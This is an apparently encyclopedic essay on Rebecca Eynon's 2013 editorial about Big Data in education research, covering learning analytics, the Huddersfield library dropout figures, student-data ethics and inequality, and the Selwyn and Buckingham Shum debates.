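# Rebecca Eynon's 2013 editorial on Big Data and education research

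## The editorial and the case for Big Data in education

"The rise of Big Data" is a 2013 editorial by Rebecca Eynon, a social scientist at the University of Oxford, published in the journal *Learning, Media and Technology* (volume 38, issue 3, pages 237 to 240). In the subtitle, Eynon asked what the trend meant for research on education, technology and media. Big Data here means very large, fast-growing and varied digital datasets, together with the capacity to search, combine and cross-reference them. Eynon considered what the growing use of such data in education meant for ethics, inequality and the questions researchers can ask.

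From 2011 to 2021, Eynon co-edited the journal that published the editorial, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Rebecca Eynon* profile. Her work concerns the relationships between education, the internet and inequalities, according to the University of Oxford's *Rebecca Eynon* page. Journal editors use editorials to tell readers which problems deserve attention. Eynon's editorial reports no experiment, so it contains no result to replicate or overturn. Readers can ask whether she picked the right problems and what became of them.

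Eynon's editorial describes a claim circulating at the time, that Big Data amounted to a "paradigm shift" in how people make sense of the world and do research on it (p. 237). Some people believed this about schools and universities too.

### The basic terms

Suppose a thirteen-year-old does her fractions homework on a learning platform. She logs in at 7.42 in the evening, watches half of a video, gets the third question wrong twice, opens a hint, answers correctly forty seconds later and logs out with two questions blank. The platform records each of these steps and when it happened, whereas on paper her teacher would see only the work she handed in.

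These are digital trace data, the records people leave when they use digital systems. Eynon (2022), in *Datafication and the role of schooling*, calls "digital trace data" a more accurate name for what people in education usually call Big Data. She separates them from older collections such as exam results, enrolment records and the UK's National Pupil Database, which can also contain millions of data points but come from exams, audits and surveys. Trace data arrive in or near real time, in many formats, and at a level of detail that a teacher watching a classroom may not be able to match.

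Learning analytics means collecting and analysing data about learners to understand and improve their learning and the environment in which it happens. In the fractions example, a dashboard shows the teacher the next morning that eleven of her pupils needed the hint on question three, and she teaches that step again. Educational data mining means developing computational methods that find patterns in data from educational settings. The field has its own conferences and journal under the International Educational Data Mining Society. A researcher in this field might use the logs of a hundred thousand pupils to build a method that infers which misconception a pupil holds from the order and timing of their wrong answers.

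Learning analytics and educational data mining overlap a good deal. In *The Potential of Learning Analytics and Big Data*, Charlton, Mavrikis and Katsifli reproduce a comparison by George Siemens and Ryan Baker, in which the fields differ mostly in whether people or software make the judgements. People in learning analytics use automated discovery to support human judgement, and want to inform teachers and learners. People in educational data mining prioritise automated discovery, and more often want the software to adapt without human involvement.

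Datafication means turning more and more of an activity, here education, into data that someone can process and act on. In their May/June 2013 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Rise of Big Data*, Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger used the word for the ability to turn previously unquantified aspects of the world into data. The half-watched video is a small example. Pupils have always stopped paying attention partway through explanations, but until recently nobody recorded the minute at which they did.

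### What the enthusiasts promised

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, Eynon's colleague at the Oxford Internet Institute, was Professor of Internet Governance and Regulation there. In 2013 he and Kenneth Cukier, data editor of *The Economist*, published a widely read book, *Big Data*.

A researcher who wants to know whether diagrams help pupils with fractions has traditionally recruited some classes, hoped that they resembled the rest, and started again with a new sample for the next question. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger wanted researchers to collect and use a lot of data instead, and to accept some messiness in exchange. The book's shorthand was "N = all", meaning that the study includes everyone the researcher cares about. One attraction for education is that researchers can study small groups. A sample of five hundred pupils may contain only two who are deaf and have recently changed schools,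 too few to learn anything from, while a national platform may have thousands.

MacKinnon (2013), in *We urgently need to safeguard free will*, interviewed Mayer-Schönberger that August about what Big Data meant for teaching. Mayer-Schönberger expected textbook authors to find out which parts of their books worked, and institutions to learn which teacher suited which class. He also expected data to have value beyond the purpose they were first collected for. If homework clicks can answer questions that nobody has thought of yet, there is always a reason to keep all of them.

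Advocates also argued that Big Data could make learning visible as it happens. Siemens and Long (2011), in *Penetrating the Fog*, an article for university leaders, pointed out that a lecture or a printed book leaves few traces and that a hallway conversation "essentially vaporizes", whereas every click and every page read online can leave a record. Two years after Eynon's editorial, Walsh (2015) reported in *What Big Data Means* that Chris Dede, a professor at the Harvard Graduate School of Education, had compared data-intensive research in education with the microscope and the telescope, which revealed kinds of data "that were always present, but never before accessible". The comparison is more modest than it sounds, since researchers with a microscope still have to decide what to examine. Dede's own report said that education research still needed, among other things, new forms of assessment,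 new analytic methods, more trained people and better privacy protection. He also warned that politics and culture would continue to influence which evidence people valued and which they ignored.

*Learning with Big Data* (Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier, 2014) describes a concrete success at the language-learning app Duolingo, whose co-founder Luis von Ahn tested the order in which the app taught English pronouns. Teaching "he" and "she" first and holding back "it" for a few weeks greatly increased the number of people who kept going. This is a good example of an experiment, which is slightly different from N = all. Von Ahn changed the lesson and watched what happened, and the platform let him do this cheaply with a great many people.

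For universities, the most practical promise of Big Data was earlier help for struggling students. Siemens and Long complained that institutions that review their dropouts only once a year miss chances to intervene. Charlton and colleagues described several alternatives. The simplest is a rule, drawn from teachers' experience, that a student who has not averaged 45% on three assignments by mid-January will probably fail the year. A more elaborate system uses past students' records to find seven to ten or more factors that mattered, such as visits to course materials, hours of paid work and travel time. It then rates current students red, amber or green, every night if necessary. A commercial version from Jenzabar was running at about 70 institutions, mainly in the United States. To illustrate the limits of such models, Charlton and colleagues imagined a student who is rated safe overnight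 but whom a teacher sees the same day with his head on the desk for the second time that week. They expected any such model to have a negligible effect unless the right people read the results and acted on them.

Mayer-Schönberger told MacKinnon that being right 80% of the time is still much better than a 50:50 chance. That is true, but a model with that accuracy can still flag more students who would stay than students who would leave. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students will drop out, and a model is right about 80% of the leavers and 80% of the stayers. It flags 80 leavers and 180 stayers, so more than two thirds of the flagged students would have stayed. If a flag leads to a friendly phone call, the mistakes do little harm and 80 students are offered help in time, which helps explain why some writers argue that universities have a duty to use the data they hold. The same error rate looks much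 worse if a flag leads an adviser to steer a student away from a hard course.

Mayer-Schönberger made his boldest claim when MacKinnon asked whether education, in trying to become massive and global, was losing the personal contact on which Oxford's tutorials depend. "Oxford is an expensive anomaly," he replied. It does not scale, and it restricts who can get in. He said billions of people need institutions that combine quality with volume, and he thought big data was a key technology for achieving this. His argument is about inequality, so critics who worry about inequality have to answer it. Access to good teaching already depends on money and selection, so for most of the world's students the alternative to a data-driven tutor is no tutor at all. But the interview offers no evidence that data-driven teaching comes anywhere near the quality of a tutorial. When asked how new technologies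 had changed education in his experience, Mayer-Schönberger said it was too early to tell.

### Whether correlation is enough

In June 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor in chief of *Wired*, went much further than these hopes, claiming that large datasets were making the scientific method obsolete. The education enthusiasts mostly did not share this view. Anderson (2008), in *The End of Theory*, began with the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. He argued that scientists had put up with wrong models because they had nothing better, but that Google had shown another way. It ranked web pages by the statistics of incoming links without any account of why one page was better than another, and it translated between languages without knowing them. Anderson thought science could likewise put the numbers into very large computing clusters, let algorithms find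 the patterns, and stop asking for mechanisms. "Correlation is enough," he wrote. His best scientific example was the biologist Craig Venter, who had sequenced DNA from seawater and air and inferred thousands of new species from sequences that matched nothing in the database, while knowing almost nothing else about the organisms.

Three days later, CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called the essay "a new low point" for the magazine's coverage of technology. Even Mayer-Schönberger told MacKinnon that the end of theory was "preposterous". He thought researchers would still need theories, but would often do better to learn what is happening than to wait to find out why.

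Anderson's claim fails in education when the aim is to change an outcome. Siemens and Long cite a study by Libby Morris, Catherine Finnegan and Sz-Shyan Wu, who found that students who completed online courses differed significantly from those who withdrew on measures such as pages viewed, messages posted and hours spent. That correlation may be all a university needs to predict who will withdraw, but it is not enough to decide what to do about it. Viewing more pages may help students finish, or students who are already doing well may view more pages, in which case making the others view more would achieve nothing. Teachers nearly always want to change an outcome as well as predict it, so they need some idea of the cause.

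Researchers in learning analytics generally saw this. Siemens and Long reproduced Anderson's most quoted passage to show how much had changed, but they also wrote that "learning is messy" and warned that a field confined to behavioural data risked a return to behaviourism, the theory that treats learning as observable responses and leaves out thought. Charlton and colleagues held that working with any data requires a hypothesis and some idea of which patterns might matter. The field has since made theory a formal requirement. *Reimagining Learning Analytics*, a report for the field's scholarly society by Manly, Divjak and colleagues (2026), defines learning analytics as work that yields "theoretically relevant and actionable insights". It also treats papers without a sound basis in learning theory as out of scope for the society's conference and journal. The 2011 definition did not mention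 theory, so the report is better evidence of the field's later position than of its position when Eynon wrote.

### boyd and Crawford's critical questions

The fullest reply to Anderson before the editorial was *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012), by danah boyd and Kate Crawford, two social scientists then at Microsoft Research. They quoted and rejected his claim that with enough data the numbers speak for themselves. They defined Big Data as a cultural, technological and scholarly phenomenon that rests on technology, analysis and mythology working together. Technology is the computing power to gather and link large datasets. Analysis is the search for patterns in order to make economic, social, technical or legal claims. Mythology is the widespread belief that large datasets offer a higher form of knowledge, "with the aura of truth, objectivity, and accuracy". Including mythology is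 unusual because it makes people's faith in the data part of what is being studied, such as a head teacher's trust in a dashboard because it shows numbers.

boyd and Crawford's paper consists of six "provocations". Most of the examples come from social media, but the problems also apply to schools. They insisted that Big Data is not the same as whole data, despite the hope of N = all. Not everyone uses Twitter, and accounts do not match users one to one, since some people have several accounts and others share one. Similarly, a pupil may share a login with her brother, or work on paper because the internet at home is unreliable. The data therefore cover only those who logged in, and the missing pupils are unlikely to be a random selection.

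A larger dataset does not prevent false patterns either. A data miner once showed a strong correlation between the S&P 500 stock index and butter production in Bangladesh, which boyd and Crawford cite as an example of apophenia, seeing patterns where none exist. An analyst who tests 2,000 unrelated platform measures against exam results at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 100 to look significant by chance, however many pupils are in the dataset.

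They also argued that claims to objectivity are misleading, because someone has to decide which attributes to count and which to ignore. They added that data lose meaning outside their context. Phone records may show that a worker spends more time with colleagues than with a spouse, but this does not mean the colleagues matter more. Similarly, a record of ten minutes on a page of algebra could mean that the pupil was concentrating, stuck or out of the room.

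The provocation about ethics applies directly to education, because its main case involved students. In 2006 a Harvard-based research group began gathering the Facebook profiles of 1,700 college users to study how their friendships and interests changed, and later released the data in supposedly anonymous form. Other researchers soon found that they could re-identify parts of the dataset. None of the students had known that their data was being collected. boyd and Crawford concluded that access to data does not amount to permission, and they doubted that university ethics boards understood the techniques well enough to protect people.

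Their last point was about unequal access to data. Companies hold the largest datasets and may refuse access, sell it, or give outsiders a small extract, which divides researchers into the "Big Data rich" and the "Big Data poor". Researchers without access cannot reproduce or check the others' claims, and those with access have a reason to avoid questions that might annoy the company. This objection applies to much of the enthusiasts' evidence. The Duolingo result, for instance, came from the head of the company, who used records that the company controlled.

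## Eynon's questions about ethics, research methods and inequality

The year after boyd and Crawford's paper, Eynon asked some of the same questions about education, where the people in the data are often children and the organisation that collects the data may also grade them.

Other researchers have quoted two passages from the first page of Eynon's editorial (p. 237). One is the "paradigm shift" claim, and the other lists people's hopes that data will make education more efficient, transparent and competitive, and help to evaluate performance. Eynon seems to have been reporting what others claimed, though out of context both passages can look like her own opinions. Prinsloo, Archer and colleagues (2015), in *Big(ger) Data as Better Data in Open Distance Learning*, quote the first as one of the claims that make critical scholarship necessary. Selwyn's *Data entry*, published in the same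 journal as the editorial, quotes the list as what educational data mining "promises". *Datafying Education*, a symposium abstract from the European Conference on Educational Research (ECER), repeats the list almost word for word, grants such claims "some merit" and calls for a more critical debate. It also cites Eynon for the view that researchers had done little to explore how data use affects equality and social justice. The two quoted passages don't include her reasoning on ethics, methods or inequality, so most of the detail has to come from researchers who worked on the same problems.

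Eynon's talks are separate from the editorial, but they suggest a similar attitude. In her slides for "Making our mark", she described Big Data as neither perfect nor just hype, and urged social scientists to learn data science and combine it with other methods. She wanted them to take part in Big Data research while continuing to ask difficult questions.

### The Huddersfield library figure

A finding from the University of Huddersfield, in northern England, illustrates why these questions matter, though Eynon does not use it as an example. In September 2013, MacKinnon (2013) reported in *What's so big about big data?* that the university had compared library records with dropout rates and found that students who did not use the library were seven times as likely to drop out. MacKinnon called this a dramatic statistic that traditional methods could hardly have produced. The article, published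 on the website of OEB, a conference on learning technology, linked the figure to another article from August 2013, not to the researchers' own account.

Their account is a 2012 post on a University of Huddersfield project blog, *Discovering the Impact of Library Use and Student Performance*, and it includes what the project's analyst called a "BIG health warning". The exact figure, 7.19, is for electronic resources such as online journals. Students who never downloaded a PDF were 7.89 times more likely to drop out, and those who never used a library computer were 2.82 times more likely. The sample was too small to test book loans or visits to the building, so the famous figure about "using the library" covers neither.

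The analyst also had to work around unreliable data on students' year of study, which mattered because third-year students had had longer to use the library than first-years. The analyst therefore looked only at 2010–11 and sorted students into users and non-users, counting anyone with a single use as a user. The analyst included only dropouts who left in the third term, so that everyone had had two terms in which to log in. There were too few dropouts to analyse full-time and part-time students separately. If part-time students log in less and leave more often, that alone could produce some of the difference.

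By August 2012 the analyst had found a better method: comparing how much each student had used the library during the first two terms. In the University of Huddersfield's *FINDINGS post 3* (2012), the differences between students who left and those who stayed are statistically significant for loans, hours logged into e-resources and PDF downloads, but very small. Among full-time students on the main campus, library visits and computer use no longer had a significant relationship with dropping out. The analyst concluded that non-use could not predict dropout on its own, though it might be a useful warning alongside tutors' comments and missed lectures. MacKinnon's article, published thirteen months later, used the original figure without any of these caveats.

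Even when students who don't use the library's e-resources are seven times as likely to leave as those who do, most of them can still stay. Suppose a university has 10,000 students, of whom 2,000 never log in to the e-resources. If 1% of the users and 7% of the non-users leave in the third term, 1,860 of the 2,000 non-users stay. The real numbers at Huddersfield were different, but the analyst also noted that far more non-users stayed than left.

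The pattern is probably not unique to Huddersfield. *Evidence Summary* describes a study in Western Australia in which 39% of students who withdrew by the end of their first semester in 2010 had never used the library's online resources, compared with 20.4% of those who stayed. Non-users' odds of withdrawing were therefore about two and a half times as high. Some of the students who withdrew may have left before they had much chance to log in. Huddersfield avoided this problem by counting only third-term dropouts.

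### Using data because they exist

Libraries record loans to get their books back, and they ask for a password because publishers restrict access to journals. Huddersfield's staff found further uses for these records. Stone (2015), in *Library impact data*, traces the project to a working group that in 2009 began to investigate which groups of students used the library little or not at all, a question that had come up in an equality assessment. After negotiating with Student Services, the group linked library use to final grades. A later phase added age, gender, ethnicity, country and subject, and looked at who dropped out. Each step seems reasonable, and the first had an admirable purpose, but a student who logged in to read an article could end up in a study of who drops out.

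The ethical question is what universities may do with data they happen to have. Students can normally refuse to take part in research, and ethics committees insist on informed consent. But Prinsloo and Rowe (2015), in *Ethical considerations in using student data in an era of 'big data'*, point out that very few universities tell students that their behaviour may be monitored, or let them opt out. They also think it would be irresponsible and unethical for universities not to use student data, since universities are accountable for how well their courses work. On this view, choosing not to look at data that could reveal a struggling student is also an ethical choice.

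Huddersfield took some care over privacy. Someone removed the student ID numbers before the analyst received the data, and the analyst merged small categories, some with only half a dozen students. But the analyst thought that combining Chinese students with a small group of Black students, though it might protect both, would make little sense in a study of how different groups use the library.

Anonymous records work well for a study, but to use the finding as an early warning, a university has to attach names to them again. The student then has more at stake. A tutor may see that she has been flagged and expect less of her, and the flag may stay on her record after the bad term is over. Prinsloo and Rowe suggest that universities let students add context to their data and agree a date after which the data expire. Adding context would help a student who had spent the term caring for a parent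 and wanted the university to know. It would help less if she preferred to keep the matter private, because the flag would then remain unexplained.

### Predicting and explaining

The Huddersfield figures, like the page views that Siemens and Long cited, may help to predict which students will leave, but they don't show why. For that, the university would need to know what would have happened to the same students if they had used the library more.

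At least three explanations fit the same figures. Reading may help students to pass, so that those who don't read fail and leave. Illness, debt or long hours of paid work may keep a student away from the library and also drive her out of university. Or a student may decide to leave, and then stop reading because she no longer sees the point. Encouraging her to log in would help in the first case and do little in the others. The project's analyst gave a similar warning using international data in which people who own televisions live longer. Wealth explains both, so we shouldn't expect buying a television to lengthen anyone's life.

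To find out, the university could run an experiment in which it offers a random half of its non-users help with using the library, then compares how many in each half dropped out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dropouts from 7% to 5%, the experiment would need about 2,200 non-users in each half, more than twice as many as the imaginary university has in total.

Even if not using the library is only a symptom of trouble, it is a good reason for a tutor to ask how a student is getting on. But a compulsory library course makes sense as a way to prevent dropout only if library use itself helps students stay. Requiring students to log in could also stop the university from spotting those in trouble, because they could log in too.

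Stone acknowledges that a loan or a log-in does not guarantee that a student has read or understood anything. Entries through the library gate had no significant relationship with grades, and at Huddersfield the project team thought this was because the building also housed Student Services. Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a sound measure. Earlier work at Manchester Metropolitan University had suggested that students who used resources overnight got worse grades. Huddersfield's raw totals seemed to support this, since students who got thirds (the lowest honours class) were the heaviest users at around four or five in the morning. But students with better grades used e-resources more overall, and when the analyst instead calculated what share of each student's use fell in each hour, the patterns were almost identical across grades.

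Wilson (2017) contrasts such records with data from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Physicists there used detailed theories of what a collision should produce to decide what to observe, then built detectors to observe it. Universities bought learning platforms mainly to distribute course materials, and the platforms happened to record clicks. There is no theory of how many clicks amount to understanding. The comparison is a little unfair, since hardly any research on people would meet the standard of particle physics, but Wilson is right that a huge volume of incidental data does not make up for not knowing what the data measure. *Learning analytics*, a study of professionals learning online, likewise found the relationship between learning and digital traces "far from trivial".

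Some questions go unasked because there is no convenient data to answer them. A university cannot learn from log-ins whether a student felt she belonged or whether leaving was the right decision for her. A student who leaves for a good job and one who leaves in despair may both be recorded simply as dropouts. Prinsloo and colleagues report that the University of South Africa, with more than 360,000 students, lacked a nuanced definition of dropping out. They want researchers there to balance the "what" that patterns provide with the "why" that needs more traditional research. Universities can also try to measure feelings. Wilson describes a system at the University of New England in Australia in which students chose emoticons to record how they felt about their courses, and the university counted them. The counts might well identify an unhappy class, but someone would still have to ask the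 students what was wrong.

Eynon's advice to combine methods makes sense here. The Huddersfield project did some of this by holding focus groups, including one with computing and engineering students that helped staff understand how those students used the library. Interviews have weaknesses too, because people forget things and may not want to admit why they stopped working. But logs and interviews tend to be wrong in different ways, so researchers can use each to find some of the errors in the other.

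### Who is in the data and who benefits

At a spring 2014 meeting in Manchester on big data in the social sciences, Eynon warned against the naive belief that big data are complete data. Huddersfield's early work on grades left out part-time students, distance learners, postgraduates and courses too small for the team to guarantee anonymity. Leaving out the small courses protected their students' privacy, but it also meant that the university learned nothing about those students.

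A dataset that includes every student can still omit the information that matters most for inequality. Prinsloo and colleagues note that the University of South Africa's databases recorded gender, ethnicity, age and educational background, but not living standards or access to technology. Researchers relied on sample surveys of students for that information. Without it, an analyst may see that a student rarely logs in but be unable to tell that she shares one phone with her family.

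Access to data is also unequal. Selwyn distinguishes people who can "do data" from those who have data done to them. He borrows a hierarchy from the media theorist Lev Manovich in which most people only create data, while few have the means to collect them or the expertise to analyse them. Students are usually at the bottom of this hierarchy. Huddersfield did publish an anonymised dataset from the project's first phase for anyone to use. But a student can't use it to find out whether the university has flagged her or how it arrived at the flag, and she needs to know both to dispute it.

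Who gains or loses then depends on what the university does. Stone reports that at Huddersfield, Chinese students borrowed fewer items and used fewer e-resources than UK students, and Black and Asian students visited the library more often than white students. Arts students used e-resources least of the main subject groups, and law students used the library far less than other social science students. Most of the differences between demographic groups were small. Still, a single cut-off for low e-resource use would probably flag a disproportionate number of arts students, including many who were doing well with physical materials.

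The harm can be much greater when a system makes decisions about people. MacKinnon describes an algorithm that St George's, a medical school in London, used from the 1970s for the first stage of admissions. By 1979 it agreed with the selection committee 90–95% of the time. No one discovered until 1986 that it was discriminating against women and people with non-European names, because it reproduced the bias in the committee's decisions. Checking the algorithm against those decisions could not have revealed the problem, since copying the committee's bias made it look more accurate.

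According to Stone, Sharman and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Impact*, Huddersfield began trying in 2014 to raise library use among the groups that used it least, and drew on staff's knowledge of each subject to choose suitable help. If the university was wrong about the cause, some students sat through a library session they didn't need. A university worried about its completion rate could use the same kind of data less kindly, by admitting fewer people from the groups most likely to leave.

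## How other researchers used and disputed these concerns

Researchers who cited Eynon's editorial tended to borrow a phrase or a reference from it and then make their own arguments. Selwyn uses only the passage on educational data mining already mentioned. Prinsloo and colleagues cite the editorial for the "paradigm shift" claim and otherwise only as one of several references on privacy, surveillance and the nature of evidence. Yu and Couldry (2020), in *Education as a domain of natural data extraction*, cite it once, for the term "learning analytics", already in use by 2011. None of them discusses her reasoning. The ECER symposium abstract comes closer to doing so, because it credits her with a point about equality.

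The researchers who disputed such concerns weren't answering Eynon either. Buckingham Shum (2019), in *Critical Data Studies, Abstraction and Learning Analytics*, replies to Selwyn and to social science critics in general. Wilson and four co-authors, whose comparison with particle physics is described earlier, object to how boyd, Crawford and others write about Big Data, and do not cite Eynon. Their objections may still apply to her, but only where she shared the views they dispute.

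### Selwyn's four concerns

Selwyn's article appeared online in May 2014, the year after the editorial, and in print in 2015. He set out four concerns and wanted education researchers to treat data as political, meaning that people's values and interests affect what gets recorded and what happens to it.

One concern was that data systems would reproduce existing inequalities or create new ones. Selwyn points to the gap between people who can "do data" and people who have data done to them. He also cites a study of US schools by Militello and colleagues, in which classroom teachers tended to conclude from assessment data that they should change their own practice, while principals tended to conclude that other people should change theirs. The work of responding to test results could therefore fall to teachers rather than principals.

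Selwyn also expected data to strengthen managerialism, the habit of running schools and universities through targets, audits and performance measures. He thought managers with enough data would start to treat unsolvable social problems as solvable statistical ones. His starkest example is the "evidence-based" closure of a US school that served a mostly African American community. Khalifa and colleagues, who studied the closure, describe its consequences as oppressive and unjust, though the officials thought they were only carrying out a technical task.

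Selwyn's third concern was "dataveillance", which means monitoring people through the records they leave instead of watching them directly. Institutions can then judge a student by the group she resembles, and act on that judgement before she has done anything. He also cites Dan Knox's argument that tracking on online courses creates suspicion between academics, administrators and students, and makes people less willing to take intellectual risks. For example, a pupil who knows that the platform logs every wrong answer might reasonably skip the hard optional questions, so she would learn less even though her record would look better.

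Selwyn worried that education would come to mean whatever is easiest to measure. Koyama and Menken studied how US schools counted and tracked immigrant students, and found that the figures made these students look like a cause of their schools' failure. Someone who spent a week in the classroom might have described them as people learning a second language. Selwyn borrowed Manovich's distinction between "deep data" about a few people and "surface data" about many, and thought digital systems mostly supply surface data.

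Selwyn's concerns about inequality and measurement overlap with Eynon's questions, and his account of managerialism adds a good deal about how institutions use numbers to govern people. But most of his examples involve test scores and official statistics, which schools collected long before they had learning platforms. They are decent evidence of how institutions use those numbers. Institutions will plausibly treat clicks the same way, but the examples don't show this directly.

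Selwyn devoted most of his last pages to questions for other researchers. He wanted them to find out what data schools and universities hold, who uses the data and why, whether anyone reuses them for other purposes, and what happens to the people involved. He thought this would take programming and statistics as well as social theory. Eynon similarly advised social scientists to learn data science. Selwyn also wanted researchers to help students and communities analyse data for their own ends.

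### Incomplete records at the University of South Africa

Selwyn's question about what data an institution holds can be hard to answer even for people who work there. Four of the five people who wrote the study of the University of South Africa worked in institutional research there, supplying the university with analysis. Prinsloo and colleagues accept that Big Data has potential, and ask what the university would have to change before bigger data became better data.

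They found records scattered across systems that departments had built for their own purposes. Student administration, learner management, human resources, finance and buildings each had their own data warehouse and reporting tools. This worked well enough for running each department but made it hard to combine the records to study students. Some records had no date stamps, so analysts could not use them to trace changes over time. Staff could also alter some data unrelated to their own work.

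When the university changed which courses made up which qualifications, it could also overwrite its record of the old structure. Suppose a department drops a compulsory statistics course from a degree in the same year that it introduces extra tutoring, and more students graduate. Without the old course list, an analyst may well give the tutoring all the credit. Reorganisations cause a similar problem, because many institutions attach old enrolments and exam results to a newly created college as if it had always existed.

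The university also found out that students had left only when they failed to submit assignments, sit the exam or register again. It had no way to record and respond to a student who had not logged in for more than a week, which is about the simplest warning learning analytics can offer. Despite the university's size, its data was therefore a long way from N = all, and Prinsloo and colleagues themselves say it fell short of the usual definitions of Big Data.

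They propose connecting the systems, training analysts in new skills and making someone clearly responsible for each set of data. They also want the university to stay sceptical about what data can do and to employ people who know the institution well enough to interpret the results. They do not claim that their findings apply elsewhere. Still, the case casts doubt on the assumption, common among enthusiasts and some critics, that institutions know a great deal about their students. Patchy records give students some unintended privacy, but they can also lead a university to the wrong conclusion about a particular student.

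### How companies describe student data

Yu and Couldry studied eight organisations that sell or promote educational technology, including Pearson, Blackboard, IBM Watson Education, Knewton and Impero Education. They read the organisations' websites, reports, marketing and blog posts to find out how this material made constant data collection seem normal.

The companies often wrote about data as a natural resource. Blackboard called its combined dataset "raw material for our data scientists". Pearson contrasted the "digital desert" of the past, when data were scarce and expensive, with a rising "digital ocean". Yu and Couldry object that, unlike seawater, a record of a child's wrong answers exists because a company built software to make it. If people think the data were simply there, they are less likely to ask whether anyone should have collected them.

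Yu and Couldry also noticed a change in who seemed to be responsible for teaching. Someone at Knewton described recommending material without data on students' proficiency as "completely irresponsible", which makes an ordinary teacher with a textbook sound negligent. Impero, which sells software that lets a teacher see every pupil's screen at once, wrote that "Real-time monitoring is not about policing kids" and presented it as a way to teach good digital citizenship. IBM said its systems would assist teachers and not replace them, but Yu and Couldry think teachers would end up supporting the software, because it would increasingly determine what counted as knowledge about a pupil.

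Their evidence comes from marketing. They did no research in classrooms, and they acknowledge that teachers and pupils may resist the systems or use them differently. A school might buy Impero's software and rarely open the screen that shows every pupil. But marketing is reasonable evidence of what a company hopes to sell, and head teachers read it when deciding what to buy.

### The duty to use data

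Kitto, Lupton and colleagues (2016) give the best reply from learning analytics researchers. They take seriously the worry that a student may believe a system's prediction that she will fail and give up, so that the system helps to cause the failure. But they also cite Sharon Slade and Paul Prinsloo for the view that it can be highly unethical to know that a student is likely to fail and do nothing. The student may be spending a lot of money on a course she is unlikely to pass.

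This is a strong argument. Most people would blame a tutor who saw that a student was in trouble and kept quiet, and it's hard to see why a university should be excused because the warning came from software. If the university refuses to look at the data, the student has to rely on a tutor noticing, which probably favours confident students who know how to ask for help.

However, the duty applies only if the prediction is good enough to act on and the university has some help to offer. Being flagged doesn't help a student who then has to wait three months for counselling. The duty to act on what the university already knows also doesn't require it to find out more. If attendance records already identify most of the students in trouble, the university has little reason under this argument to start logging what students read late at night.

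Prinsloo helped make the duty argument and also led the sceptical study of his own university's records, so these researchers don't divide neatly into supporters and critics of data.

### The 2019 exchange with Selwyn

In 2018 the organisers of the field's main conference invited Selwyn to give a keynote. The next year the *Journal of Learning Analytics* published a written version, *What's the Problem with Learning Analytics?* (Selwyn, 2019), with four commentaries and an editorial by Buckingham Shum. Selwyn warned that learning analytics could entrench the status quo, disempower vulnerable groups and make public education serve a profit-seeking data economy.

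Buckingham Shum wrote that the field should engage deeply with its critics "or it will stagnate". Not all the commentators agreed with Selwyn. According to Buckingham Shum, Carolyn Rosé argued that every discipline simplifies, including those that rely on interviews, because people can only pay attention to so much. Alfred Essa called Selwyn an "educational romantic" and cited Jorge Luis Borges's story about Funes, a man who remembers every detail of everything he has seen and so can hardly generalise. A teacher with thirty pupils has to generalise too. Rosé and Essa are right that simplifying is not a fault in itself, but Selwyn can fairly reply that it matters who chooses what to leave out.

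Rebecca Ferguson's commentary, *Ethical Challenges for Learning Analytics* (2019), was more conciliatory. It proposed six challenges for the field, building on an earlier list that included the duty to act, students' consent, fairness, privacy and data ownership. Buckingham Shum reports that she revised the earlier list in response to Selwyn. She thought the field's ethics specialists already knew about most of his concerns and were working on them to varying degrees. She pointed out that data can expose inequalities as well as entrench them. A university that keeps no records by ethnicity, for instance, will struggle to show that it is marking some groups unfairly.

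Buckingham Shum argued that the tools have "no essential moral status". People designed them and can redesign them, ideally with students and teachers who have had little say so far. He was frustrated by critics who faulted systems without suggesting anything better, and he thought that calling the technology inherently destructive would leave it to powerful people who understand less about teaching. He also disagreed with Selwyn's suggestion that there was less and less need for universities to develop learning analytics. He wanted universities to build prototypes that would show companies what good software could do, because many commercial dashboards had little apparent basis in teaching.

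### Different kinds of Big Data

In a 2017 *First Monday* article, Wilson and co-authors complained that people on both sides treated Big Data as one thing. They noted that boyd and Crawford had grouped genetic sequences, social media interactions, health records and phone logs as traces people leave behind. These kinds of data differ in how people produce them, what they measure and which statistical methods suit them. The complaint might also apply to Eynon, since her editorial has "Big Data" in its title, though her later preference for "digital trace data" partly answers it.

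Wilson and co-authors thought that being specific about learning analytics made its problems easier to see. Much of it is borrowed from business, where companies use people's past behaviour to sell them more. When Wilson looked up trains to Stirling, the website showed her advertisements for childcare, although she has no children. That mistake did almost no harm, but a bad recommendation about what to study could waste a student's term.

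Wilson and co-authors also discuss Course Signals, a system at Purdue University in the United States that alerted students who were less active online than their classmates. They accept that it improved retention, although Prinsloo and colleagues refer readers to Doug Clow's critical appraisal of such claims. But Wilson and co-authors suggest that a student who can be rescued by a message about spending too little time online was probably not struggling to understand the material. The system may have detected competing commitments or poor time management. Detecting these would still be useful, but it does not measure learning.

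Drawing on their comparison with public health, Wilson and co-authors suggest that universities could use analytics to change their own teaching at least as much as to change students' behaviour. For example, if half the class gets stuck on the week-four material, the university could rewrite it. In public health, studies of traffic-light labels on food found no effect on sales of healthy and unhealthy products, and campaigners increasingly called for rules and taxes on food companies instead.

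### Whether better design is enough

Learning analytics researchers have put a lot of work into rules and design. *Practical ethics for building learning analytics* (2019) refers to the field's "numerous checklists and frameworks" for respecting students' privacy and avoiding harm. Buckingham Shum also wants better software and a larger role for the people who have to use it.

Other critics doubt that this addresses the main problem. In *Who owns educational theory?*, Williamson examined a learning analytics laboratory at Stanford University and a research centre at Pearson, and was concerned with the expert power gained by owning the technology for analysing educational data. Yu and Couldry also object to the purpose of these systems, because they think continuous monitoring conflicts with a child's autonomy even if the dashboard is improved.

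The two sides share some common ground. Yu and Couldry accept that extensive data collection might be beneficial if people consented to it. Selwyn calls for better design, with more openness and real control for users, as well as a different political economy for the industry. Buckingham Shum wants to change the policies that reward companies for how they design tools, sell them and profit from the data. The two sides disagree mostly about how much designers can achieve while ownership stays the same.

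A well-designed platform could show the thirteen-year-old doing her fractions homework why it classified her as struggling, let her correct the record and let her delete it at the end of the year, and good rules could require all of this. But someone would still have to decide whether the company may use her mistakes to build its next product, whether her school can take its records elsewhere if the price doubles, and whether anyone needs to time her answers at all.

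## Whether the questions anticipated later work on AI in education

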